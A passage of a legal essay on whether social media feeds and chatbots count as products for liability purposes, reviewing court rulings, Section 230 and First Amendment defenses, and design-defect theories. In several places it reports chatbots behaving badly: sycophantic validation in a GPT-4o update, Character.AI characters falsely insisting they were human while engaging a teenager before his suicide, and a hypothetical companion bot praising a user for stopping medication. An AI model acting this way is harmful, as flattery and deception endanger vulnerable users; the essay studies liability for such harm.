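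Her third reason was that the plaintiffs were describing a course of conduct, carried out through algorithms, and that negligence was the right way to judge conduct. She compared applying product liability to it to forcing "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She dismissed all four product claims, including the two framed as negligence, but let the general negligence claim proceed, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed what it knew. Neither side had argued whether a claim for negligent failure to warn could stand outside product liability, and she did not decide the question.

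Kuhl distinguished the earlier California cases on similar grounds. A wrong chart misleads every pilot in the same way. The pharmacy software in *Hardin* was simple and treated all its users alike, so it was "perhaps amenable" to product liability. She gave no weight to the fact that the companies called their platforms products in their own business, because the label does not decide the legal question.

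Her second reason seems the weakest. People buy pickup trucks and phones for many different purposes, and those are clearly products. *Soule* already addresses unsettled expectations by having jurors apply the risk-utility test. The first reason fits some adaptive systems better than others. A company that tunes a feed to hold teenagers' attention has made a choice, and a jury can ask whether the choice was careless. The sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company's tests had missed, was more like the hidden flaws that strict liability was designed to cover.

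### One feature at a time

A month after Kuhl's ruling, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers faced the same arguments in the federal social media cases. The companies argued that their platforms are services, are intangible and resemble ideas or expression. The plaintiffs argued that the platforms are software and therefore products. Her order, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction/Personal Injury Products Liability Litigation* (2023), rejected what the court's outline of it, *Appendix A* (2023), calls the parties' "all or nothing" approach. Instead of classifying the platforms, she asked "whether the various functionalities of defendants' platforms challenged by plaintiffs are products", as quoted in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

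For each feature, she looked for a comparable tangible thing and asked whether the complaint was about the feature's function or about ideas and content. Parental controls easily met this test because physical goods have them too, such as child-resistant caps on medicine bottles. The law firm Benesch lists the companies' failure to build robust age checks among the features that she classed as products or parts of products.

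This method avoids the trouble that Kuhl had with the grandmother and the business, because an age check has the same purpose no matter who signs up. It also suits design-defect claims, which usually target one part of a design. But the answer depends on which object is chosen for comparison. A notification could be compared to an alarm clock or a letter, so a skilled lawyer can find a comparison to support either side.

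We have also learned little about adaptation from this method so far. Gonzalez Rogers took up the product question only after she had dealt with Section 230 and the First Amendment, and Section 230 had already barred the claim that the ranking algorithms were defectively designed. The remaining features were mostly fixed ones around the feed, so she did not have to find a tangible counterpart for a rule that shows each user something different.

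### The chatbot in *Garcia*

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied these ideas to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first prominent case to do so. Megan Garcia sued after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The facts below come from her complaint, which Judge Anne Conway had to accept as true at that stage of the case.

Character A.I. is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Its store rating at the time was for ages twelve and up. Sewell downloaded it in April 2023, when he was fourteen. He talked to a character described as a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, with whom he exchanged romantic and sexual messages. He also used personas of his own, which affect how the characters respond, though the complaint could not establish by how much. He withdrew from his family, quit the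 basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, exchanged a few last messages with the character he believed he loved, and died by suicide.

Garcia's main objection to the app's design was that it imitated a person too well. Characters stammered, appeared to type, and often insisted that they were human. The company replied that its chatbot was a service and that its output was speech. Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was protected speech, a ruling that bears on how to separate design from speech.

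She acknowledged that some of Garcia's complaints concerned content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. In a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she reasoned that the harmful interactions "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

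Conway also allowed Garcia to pursue Google as the maker of a component part. Garcia alleged that Google contributed intellectual property to the app, supplied the computing power it needed, and helped integrate a model that made the finished app defective. Alleging only that the app used technology similar to a model Google had made public would not have been enough. The ruling matters to developers who license their models to other companies, because it treats a language model much like a faulty part in a car.

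Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. Mealey's *Judge* (2025) reported that a chatbot is a product under Florida law and that its outputs are not protected speech. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the case as confirmation that courts are extending the social media reasoning to generative AI. But Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, by lawyers from Arnold & Porter, describes the product question as having "remained open".

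The order supports something in between, close to the reading in Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025). Conway answered the question, but only conditionally and only for claims about the app's design. Mealey's was wrong about speech, because Conway only declined to decide that issue at an early stage. Other courts are free to disagree with her. She refused to let the companies take an early appeal, and the case settled before any court had reached the merits of the product claims, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

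That reasoning has a gap, because everything a chatbot writes is possible only because someone designed the chatbot, and so almost any complaint about a reply can become a complaint about design. Conway's condition will matter only if later judges use it to reject some claims.

The three approaches would probably sort the same complaints differently. In the table below, only the first two entries in the first row and the second entry in the second row reflect actual rulings. The others are inferences from the judges' reasoning.

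| Complaint | Whole platform (Kuhl) | Feature by feature (Gonzalez Rogers) | Design of the app (Conway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app does not check ages | Not a product, so negligence only | Product | Probably a product |
| The feed gives too much weight to shares | Not a product, so negligence only | Not reached because of Section 230 | Probably a product |
| The chatbot saves notes about the user and relies on them | Probably negligence only | Depends on the comparison, perhaps to a notebook | Probably a product |
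| One reply contained bad advice | Not a product | Probably an idea, so not a product | Probably an expression, so not a product |

### Does tailoring make it a service?

The third row is the hard one for adaptive systems, and Kuhl's ruling contains the best argument there against treating them as products. Courts leave services to negligence law partly because service providers deal directly with customers, and partly because they adapt their work to each customer's needs instead of making identical units. Both reasons apply to a feed and to a chatbot with memory.

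The plaintiffs before Kuhl had addressed this in their complaint, alleging that the companies marketed the apps to the public at large and that the software was "the same for every user". Kuhl accepted that the companies applied a common algorithm to everyone, but she looked at users' experiences, which were not uniform. The disagreement is therefore about whether to examine the adaptation rule or its results. In the invented example, Ana and Ben saw different videos under a single set of weights.

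The rule seems the better choice. When a doctor adapts a treatment, the doctor exercises judgment about that patient, and courts applying negligence law decide whether the judgment was reasonable. Nobody at the company thought about Ana, and the only human judgment was the one engineers made beforehand for all users. Courts review that sort of judgment under design-defect law. Physical goods can adapt too. A thermostat that learns when a family goes to bed will heat every house differently, and it would be odd to call it a service for that reason.

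A company's continuing control over its software is a stronger reason to call it a service than tailoring is. Users of ChatGPT or Instagram never take possession of the system. The company runs it on its own computers, can change it overnight and can cut a user off. There is no point of delivery like the electricity meter. These facts make the relationship look like a continuing service, but they also mean that the company can reduce the danger long after release. Traynor argued for strict liability because he thought responsibility should fall on whoever can best reduce the danger.

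Whether software is a product may also depend on how it adapts. Ranking a feed, replying within a conversation and saving notes all happen automatically under a rule that the company has already set. In retraining, people repeatedly decide what to reward and whether to release the result, which fits Kuhl's phrase "course of conduct" quite well. A user hurt by GPT-4o's April 2025 update could complain about the version itself, which went out to everyone and looks like a product. The user could also make an ordinary allegation of negligence, that OpenAI released the update after expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

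Plaintiffs who rely heavily on personalization risk making a complaint about content, which Conway's condition excludes. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) summarizes the core allegation in *Garcia* this way, saying that "personalized" chatbot content contributed to the boy's decision. The allegation would fit more safely within her ruling as a complaint about the rule that produced such content for a lonely fourteen-year-old.

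### The ChatGPT cases

The same tension appears in the ChatGPT cases. In their petition to coordinate eight suits, the plaintiffs blamed, among other things, "a persistent memory that stockpiled intimate personal details" and heightened sycophancy. They also stressed that all eight cases involved the same version of the same product. OpenAI could answer the claims about memory and sycophancy by repeating the argument that succeeded before Kuhl, and the plaintiffs could reply that the product was the same in every case.

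In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to coordinate San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), which by then covered twelve suits. OpenAI had supported coordination, while two sets of plaintiffs, including Matthew Raine, had opposed it. Murphy paused all further challenges to the complaints until one judge, Ethan Schulman, was assigned to the whole group. In July, Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) that there were about two dozen suits and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI.

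By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, and whether ChatGPT is a product or a service was still a central question, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. The company can argue this in a demurrer, a motion claiming that a complaint fails even if all its factual claims are true, but Schulman does not appear to have ruled on one yet.

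None of the three rulings binds him. Kuhl is a trial judge in another county, and Gonzalez Rogers and Conway are federal judges, whose rulings on state law are only persuasive in a California court. *Hardin*, the nearest California appellate decision, left the question open. Murphy's order sends any appeal to the state's First Appellate District, which may become the first California court to issue a binding ruling on the question.

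A federal court in San Francisco could rule before then, because Chief Judge Richard Seeborg has refused to pause a separate wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while the state cases proceed. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that liability for failing to warn depends on which risks a company knew about, and that the risk of users harming others may differ from the risk of users harming themselves.

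### Settling the question by statute

Legislators can answer the question directly, as the European Union did in its new directive, which defines products to include software. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against their developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about the product. Injured people, the US attorney general and the states could all sue. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could keep stronger rules.

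The bill's definition of an AI system refers to predictions and recommendations, so it would probably cover both chatbots and the ranking software behind a feed. In that case, it would replace Kuhl's answer for social media as well as Conway's for chatbots. The bill is still a proposal, so for now Schulman must work from the case law.

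## Separating a system's design from the speech it delivers

Even if Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI can raise two more defenses that social media companies have relied on for years. One is Section 230, and the other is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which stops the government from restricting speech. For both, a judge has to separate what a system does from the words and pictures it delivers. That is hard with a feed because its design is largely a rule for choosing which posts each user sees, and hard with a chatbot because it writes its replies itself.

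### What the two defenses protect

In 1995, a New York trial court held the online service Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory statements. Prodigy had screened some offensive posts, so the court considered it a publisher. Congress did not want to punish services for moderating, so it overrode the ruling the next year with Section 230, which bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

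Courts usually apply a three-part test to decide whether Section 230 bars a claim, as the Ninth Circuit did in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026). The claim is barred if the defendant runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and somebody else provided the information. Companies like Meta easily meet the first condition. For the second, judges ignore the name of the claim and ask what the company would have had to do to avoid liability, so calling a platform a defective product is not enough to get a plaintiff past Section 230. If the company would have had to review, remove or withhold users' posts, the claim treats it as a publisher. A company fails the third condition if it materially contributed to whatever made the content unlawful.

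The First Amendment restricts only the government, but since 1964 the Supreme Court has applied it to damages awards in private lawsuits. The amendment protects a company's own expression, which can include its choices about which of other people's posts to carry. A company that also invokes Section 230 describes its feed as other people's speech under that statute and as its own editing under the First Amendment.

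Neither description fits a personalized system well. In the invented example, Ana saw the diet video first because of the weights the company set, her habit of sharing and a neural network's prediction. A judge could reasonably call the result the company's editing, Ana's choice or a machine's behavior, and the defenses apply differently to each.

### Harm that does not depend on a post

In 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car left the road at about 113 miles per hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed the user's speed on a photo or video. Their parents sued Snap for designing a filter that encouraged reckless driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because Snap had made the filter itself and could have removed it without altering users' messages. The court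 added that the parents could not have held Snap liable for publishing other users' videos of themselves speeding, even if those videos had encouraged the driver.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied similar reasoning to each feature in the federal social media cases in November 2023. She asked whether a company could fix the alleged defect without changing what it published or when it published it. She found that it could for roughly half of the defects the plaintiffs listed.

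| Alleged defects that Section 230 did not bar | Alleged defects that Section 230 barred |
|---|---|
| No robust age checks | Algorithms that promote addictive use |
| Weak parental controls | Feeds with no beginning or end |
| No tools for users to limit their own time | No default limits on the length or frequency of sessions |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | No blocks on use at night or during school hours |
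| Obstacles to reporting predators and abuse material | Suggesting minors' accounts to adult strangers |
| Filters that alter a person's appearance | Publishing minors' locations |
| No labels on filtered images | Short-form, disappearing and private content |
| Timing of notifications about the platform's own content | Timing of notifications about other users' content |

The First Amendment barred the claim about the platform's own notifications, such as awards, because they are its speech. A claim that the companies had failed to warn users about known risks was among those that survived.

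Some of these distinctions are narrow. A time limit that users set for themselves is in the left column, while the same limit as a default setting is in the right one. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that an optional tool leaves the company free to publish as much as it likes, but a default limit forces it to publish less. Only the default limit would affect a fourteen-year-old who never opens the settings menu.

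The results in the table are also unfavorable to plaintiffs whose complaints concern adaptation. Ranking algorithms, account suggestions and timed notifications are the features most likely to respond to an individual user, and no claim about them survived in full.

The highest court in Massachusetts was more receptive to claims about design when it ruled against Meta on April 10, 2026. The state's attorney general accuses the company of designing Instagram to hook young users and of misleading the public about its safety. The court treated these as claims about Meta's own conduct, so Section 230 did not bar them. The state is suing under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, and the ruling does not establish that Instagram is a defective product. The trial judge pushed back when Meta compared Instagram's design to a newspaper's decisions about its front page, according to Law360's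 *Meta's Newspaper Analogy Doesn't Sway Instagram Judge*.

### Ranking as editing

Federal appeals courts have been more receptive to the newspaper comparison. The plaintiff in the Fourth Circuit's *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025) alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the white supremacist who murdered her father and eight other Black people at a church in Charleston. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims because they attacked the way the algorithm sorted and distributed other people's posts. It compared this to editors deciding which articles go on the front page.

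The New York Appellate Division's *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) concerned a similar crime. In May 2022, a teenager killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued the owners of the platforms he had used, alleging that the platforms addicted him and fed him racist material. In July 2025, the court dismissed the claims by three to two. The majority was willing to assume that the platforms were products, but thought the claims failed anyway because the alleged harm came from what other people had posted.

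The majority supported this by arguing that the plaintiffs could not plausibly allege that the gunman would have murdered anyone if he had become addicted to cooking tutorials or cat videos. Replacing the content with something harmless is a useful test in other cases too. A girl who loses sleep because her feed never ends might lose just as much over cat videos, so her claim is about design. If diet videos worsened her eating disorder, football clips probably would not have, so that claim looks like one about content. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta made this kind of argument when it asked a judge to throw out a Los Angeles verdict, saying that the plaintiff was addicted to third-party content and not to the platforms.

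The test works less well on an adaptive system. A feed that learns from Ana finds whatever holds her attention, which is diet videos. Imagining the same feed full of cat videos means ignoring the adaptation, but her complaint is about the adaptation.

Justice Henry Nowak, writing for the two dissenters in the Buffalo case, rejected the newspaper comparison for a related reason. The *New York Times* chooses one set of editorials for all its readers, while a feed shows some people posts about puppies and others posts promoting white nationalism, and neither group knows what the other is seeing. Nowak also pointed out that the plaintiffs had proposed changes that could be made without altering or removing any posts, such as age checks, session timers and fewer notifications at night. He thought these were no different from removing Snap's speed filter.

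In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, decided on April 28, 2026, the Ninth Circuit considered a proposed class action by two Rohingya women seeking at least $150 billion from Meta for violence against their communities in Myanmar. They alleged that a ranking system Facebook introduced in 2009 boosted hateful posts because people reacted to them, and that the likes and comments encouraged authors to write more. The court illustrated this with two hypothetical posts by one user. A recipe for fish curry gets little response, while a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy provokes a fight and spreads further, and its author learns what to post next.

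All three judges agreed that Section 230 barred the claims. Under the court's precedents, matching users with content is publishing, even if the users never asked for it. Meta also had not materially contributed to what made the posts unlawful, since nothing in the complaint suggested that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others. The judges drew on an earlier case in which a site had used machine learning to recommend groups to individual users. They reasoned that if Section 230 protected that system, it must also protect a cruder one.

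### Ranking as the company's own speech

Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's "For You" page showed her videos of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit let her mother's suit proceed. Section 230 covers only information provided by someone else, and the court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression. The judges suggested that they might have ruled differently if Nylah had searched for the videos, because TikTok would then have been more like a library. On this view, pausing over earlier videos does not count as choosing the next ones, because a choice has to be a deliberate request.

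The Third Circuit took its premise from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision of the same year about Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' power to remove or demote posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to choose and order the posts in a feed. The Court used this reasoning to protect platforms from the government, but the Third Circuit applied it against TikTok, reasoning that recommendations that are a company's own speech cannot also be information from someone else.

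The majority in the New York Appellate Division gave two answers to *Anderson*. First, if ranking a post made it the platform's own speech, a platform would be liable for every defamatory post it ranked, which Congress passed Section 230 to prevent. Second, even if the recommendations were the platform's own speech, the First Amendment would protect them. TikTok had not raised that defense in *Anderson*, but the companies in the Buffalo case had. The judges called the combination a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" proposition in the platforms' favor.

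The first answer is better, though it proves less than the majority thought. A court could hold a company responsible for its decision to push a video at a particular child but not for the truth of everything in the video. But a jury can hardly judge that decision without looking at the video's content. Nowak answered the second point by observing that doctors and manufacturers also use words when they explain a treatment or print a warning. If the First Amendment defeated every claim that involved expression, nobody could sue over a missing warning.

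The judges who decided *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* criticized the precedents they applied. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, wrote separately to say that *Anderson* was right and that the Ninth Circuit should reconsider its precedents. She would limit "publisher" to traditional activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post. She compared a company that recommends posts to a direct marketer, a matchmaker or a recruiter. Judge Ryan Nelson also thought the Ninth Circuit had read Section 230 too broadly.

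Nelson and Berzon disagreed about personalization. Nelson suggested that algorithms tailored to individuals are more clearly outside traditional publishing than those that promote whatever is popular. Berzon saw no difference, because either kind of recommendation carries a message from the company. Nelson's view would give the plaintiffs in the social media cases a way to distinguish the 2009 algorithm from a modern feed, but it is hard to reconcile with the precedent about the site that recommended groups. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*). Law professor Eric Goldman thought the facts sounded like a straightforward Section 230 case, and the title of his post, *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, suggests that he considered the concurrences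 unnecessary.

The Knight First Amendment Institute takes a position between the two camps in a brief described in its *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The brief argues that Section 230 should cover recommendations unless they contribute to the illegality in some way beyond amplifying speech. Engineering decisions that can be separated from publication would have no immunity. Amplification is most of what a feed does, so the weight on Ana's shares would probably remain protected, while an age check would not.

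### Ranking as a response to behavior

*Moody* left open how the First Amendment applies to some feeds. In a footnote, Justice Kagan set aside "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", which give people what they appear to want without regard to independent content standards. A company that removes hate speech under its own rules is expressing a view about hate speech. It is less clear what a company expresses when its software shows a user more diet videos because she shared one.

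The majority in the New York Appellate Division found that the reservation did not help the Buffalo plaintiffs, who had not alleged that the algorithms responded "solely" to the gunman's behavior. They had alleged that the companies chose material for him to maximize his engagement, which the majority treated as an editorial choice. This seems a weak reading of the footnote. An algorithm maximizes engagement by predicting what a user will respond to, which is very close to the case that Kagan set aside. Keeping people on the app is a business goal, and it is hard to see it as a standard for content.

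California's law against addictive feeds has produced a different reading. The law, SB 976, bars platforms from giving minors feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user, unless a parent consents. Its definition of such feeds is close to a legal definition of an adaptation rule. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, challenged the law. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to block the feed provisions, but it blocked a rule about displaying like counts. Relying on *Moody*'s reservation, the court reasoned that whether a feed is expressive depends on how that feed works, so a trade association could not prove this for all its members' feeds at once.

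Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own challenges. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila again refused to block the law, saying that algorithms which predict and show "interesting" content are not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Plaintiffs in product cases will cite that ruling, because if a legislature can forbid a feed, a jury should presumably be able to find it defective.

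Feeds usually combine both kinds of decision. A platform first removes posts that break its rules, which *Moody* protects, and then ranks the rest by predicted reactions, which *Moody* may not protect. X's published formula gives weight to actions such as sharing and muting but not to subjects such as dieting. A complaint about the weights is therefore less vulnerable to a First Amendment defense than a complaint about which posts the company failed to remove.

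The algorithm in *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* qualified for Section 230 protection partly because it ranked posts without regard to what they said. A company could lose its First Amendment defense for the same reason. Going by the rulings so far, the description of the ranking affects both defenses.

| Description of the ranking | Section 230 | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging other people's posts | Bars the claim in most appeals courts | Protects the ranking if it reflects the company's content standards |
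| The company's own expression | Does not bar the claim in the Third Circuit | Probably protects the ranking |
| An automatic response to the user | Bars the claim in the Ninth Circuit | Does not protect the ranking, in Davila's view |

Plaintiffs have trouble overcoming both Section 230 and the First Amendment with one description of a ranking system. If they call the ranking the company's own speech, as in *Anderson*, they can get past Section 230 but invite a First Amendment defense. Calling it automatic weakens that defense but gives up their argument against Section 230. Berzon's narrower definition of "publisher" offers a way to avoid this conflict, because software can respond automatically to a user and still do something that no publisher did in 1996. Trial judges in the Ninth Circuit cannot adopt that definition unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes the law.

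### Few answers from the appeals

New York's highest court could have settled some of this in *Patterson*, which it heard on September 15, 2026. The questions listed in the New York Court of Appeals' *Case Issue Statements* (2026) included whether social media platforms are products. On November 23, the court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three, as Peltz (2026) reported in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*. For Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit, the unsigned majority opinion relied on causation, holding that the murders were too extraordinary a consequence of the platforms' design. A footnote limited that conclusion to cases where the features allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly.

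The majority did not rule on whether Section 230 covers those companies' algorithms. In dissent, Judge Jenny Rivera thought a jury should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice, according to Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026).

Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the deciding vote, and her concurrence may matter more than the majority opinion. Goldman (2026) explains in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that she agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products", so four of the seven judges accepted that part of the claim. Halligan also had little doubt that a plaintiff could connect a platform's design to young users' mental health, but she noted that the Buffalo plaintiffs had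 conceded that racist content was a necessary link in their chain of causation. A teenager who sues over her own compulsive use has a better chance in New York than the vote suggests.

The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling in the federal social media cases, *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, decided even less about feeds. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had allowed many claims by states and school districts to go forward, and Meta appealed immediately. Federal defendants normally can't appeal until a final judgment, with a narrow exception for rights that a trial would itself destroy, such as immunity from suit. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. Meta can raise it on appeal after a trial, so this appeal came too early.

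The judges also chose to wait because Gonzalez Rogers had said she was willing to revisit Section 230 later, and because she was skeptical of the plaintiffs' failure-to-warn theories, which she had let through "for now". The appeal did not cover her 2023 sorting of features, which she had refused to let Meta appeal early, so no higher court has reviewed the list that has shaped these cases for three years.

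Mike Masnick criticized the August ruling in a post on his site Techdirt, collected under *Section 230*. He argues that the statute's main benefit is getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible, and that a defense is worth much less if a company can have it upheld only after trial. Trial judges can still dismiss claims at the start, as they did in the Charleston case. But a company that loses at that stage now has to pay for evidence-gathering and perhaps a trial before a higher court will consider the defense, and some will settle instead.

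### When the system writes the words

Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because of its third condition, that someone else provided the content. A feed delivers a video that somebody else filmed, while a chatbot produces sentences that did not exist until the user asked. The company that trained and runs the model appears to be responsible, at least in part, for creating them. During a 2023 argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting content. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote the statute, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. OpenAI did raise it as a defense in its answer to the suit that Matthew Raine and his wife brought over their son's death.

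The company can argue that its model learned from other people's writing and that users supply the prompts. Almost any author could make the first argument. The second is stronger when the chatbot does little more than repeat what it received. A chatbot that quotes a web page in answer to a question acts somewhat like a search engine, and Section 230 might protect the quotation. A company might even argue that a user's own claims, saved in memory and repeated weeks later, are information provided by someone else.

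Experiments on memory by Mao and colleagues weaken that argument. Agents often saved a user's claim with more authority than the user had given it, and later based new advice on it. Turning a user's hunch into a confident recommendation looks like a material contribution. Sycophancy raises the same issue within a single conversation. The user supplies the mistaken belief, but the plaintiff is suing over the model's validation of it.

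The First Amendment is the more serious defense for chatbots. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies argued that its characters' words were speech and that its users had a right to receive them. Conway accepted that the company could raise its users' rights. She was not persuaded that the words were speech, because the defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words assembled by a language model are expressive. She also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, in which Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners leave content decisions to an AI tool.

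The opposing argument can rest on the rights of listeners, even when there is no human speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans send back a reply card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the people receiving the mail and did not ask whether the foreign senders had any. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made a similar argument about AI output in 2023. People use chatbots to learn about politics, medicine and religion, and a government that could censor the answers would be controlling what its citizens may read. Damages can have a similar effect, because a company that must pay whenever a conversation about suicide ends badly may stop its chatbot from discussing suicide with anyone, including novelists, nurses and grieving parents.

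This is a strong argument against treating chatbot output as outside the First Amendment, and an appeals court in some later case may reject Conway's doubts about whether the words are speech. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss a whole lawsuit. Listeners have a right to information and ideas, and many of the design changes that plaintiffs propose would take away neither. Adults would still have access to the same ideas if an app checked a child's age or a character stopped claiming to be human. Turning off memory would also leave every subject open for discussion, though users would lose replies that draw on what they had said before. But a rule that a chatbot must never mention certain methods of suicide would restrict content directly, and a court would have to decide whether the restriction is justified.

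How the company trained the model could matter too. OpenAI publishes a document describing how its models should behave, including how they should handle controversial subjects. Replies that follow such standards resemble the content moderation in *Moody*, and the company could claim them as its own expression, but it would then give up Section 230's protection because the words would be its own. OpenAI would have a harder time claiming the behavior of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it trained partly on users' ratings and soon withdrew. Behavior that a company learned from users' reactions and then disowned is close to the kind of feed that Kagan set aside in her footnote.

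## Testing the design when each user gets different behavior

A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 and the First Amendment still has to persuade a jury that the design was defective. At the trial over Osorio's saw, it was clear what the design was. In a suit over an adaptive system, the parties will probably disagree about that first, because the system behaved differently toward the user it injured than toward all the others.

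### Output, state or rule

In an invented case, Dana has talked every evening for five months to a companion chatbot, a program built to act as a friend. The chatbot has saved a note that she dislikes being told to see a doctor. One night she writes that she has stopped taking her psychiatric medication. The chatbot congratulates her, and two weeks later she is in the hospital.

Dana's lawyer could challenge the reply itself, or the state the system had reached with Dana, meaning the model, the company's hidden instructions, the saved notes and the conversation so far. The lawyer could also challenge the adaptation rule, under which the software saves preferences like Dana's and the model goes along with them.

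If the lawyer argues that the reply itself was defective, the most attractive theory is a manufacturing defect, because Dana would not have to propose a safer design and the company could not defend itself by showing how carefully it had tested the chatbot. The company surely never intended the chatbot to congratulate anyone for quitting treatment. The chatbot also picks its words partly at random, so the same message might have drawn a warning on another night. On this view, the reply was a rare departure from what the company intended, like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes.

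The usual answer comes from the debate about self-driving cars. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst 2020) cites law professor Mark Geistfeld for the view that software is copied faithfully, so a bug is present in every copy and counts as a design defect. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. One set of parameters served every user that night, and nothing went wrong in the making of Dana's chatbot. The company also chose how much randomness to allow, but that does not settle whether the defect is one of design. A bottler also chooses a process that it knows will produce a few bad bottles, and it is strictly liable for those anyway.

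The more important difference is that a bottle has a specification. An inspector can measure the thickness of the glass, whereas a company's intentions for its chatbot are mostly goals, such as not encouraging people to abandon treatment. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (Geistfeld, 2026) explains why this is a problem under the Restatement (Third), where a malfunction is a departure from the maker's manifest intent. The maker of an airbag intends it to inflate in response to certain physical triggers, so one that does so has not malfunctioned, even if the passenger is still hurt. The developer of a safety filter intends the safe outcome itself, so every harm the filter fails to prevent is a malfunction, however good the filter was.

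Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". A rival that never tried to make its chatbot careful about medication would not be liable on this theory, because its chatbot would not have departed from any such intention. Courts could avoid this result by defining intent more narrowly. Suppose the company tested its filter, found that it missed one dangerous message in twenty and released it anyway. The intended design would then be a filter with that error rate, and a miss would not depart from it. Dana could still argue that the error rate was too high, but that would be a complaint about the design.

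In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes a doctrine that would preserve part of what the manufacturing theory offers the plaintiff. Many states already accept an obvious malfunction as circumstantial evidence of a defect, much as the Ohio court accepted the collapse of Caserta's ladder. Under a similar doctrine in negligence law, a plaintiff would reach the jury without further proof of carelessness if a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it. Courts could also, or instead, apply the doctrine when a model violated a clear expectation of safety. His examples include a chatbot that validates a user's delusion that people close to him want to murder him.

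The proposal would help injured people, who may struggle to find an expert witness. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and many independent experts used to work for them, may still own shares in them or need their permission to test the models. But the proposal would help Dana only if a jury could find a clear expectation that a chatbot will not cheer a decision to quit medication, since a human friend who did so would usually have committed no crime.

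### The state of one user's system

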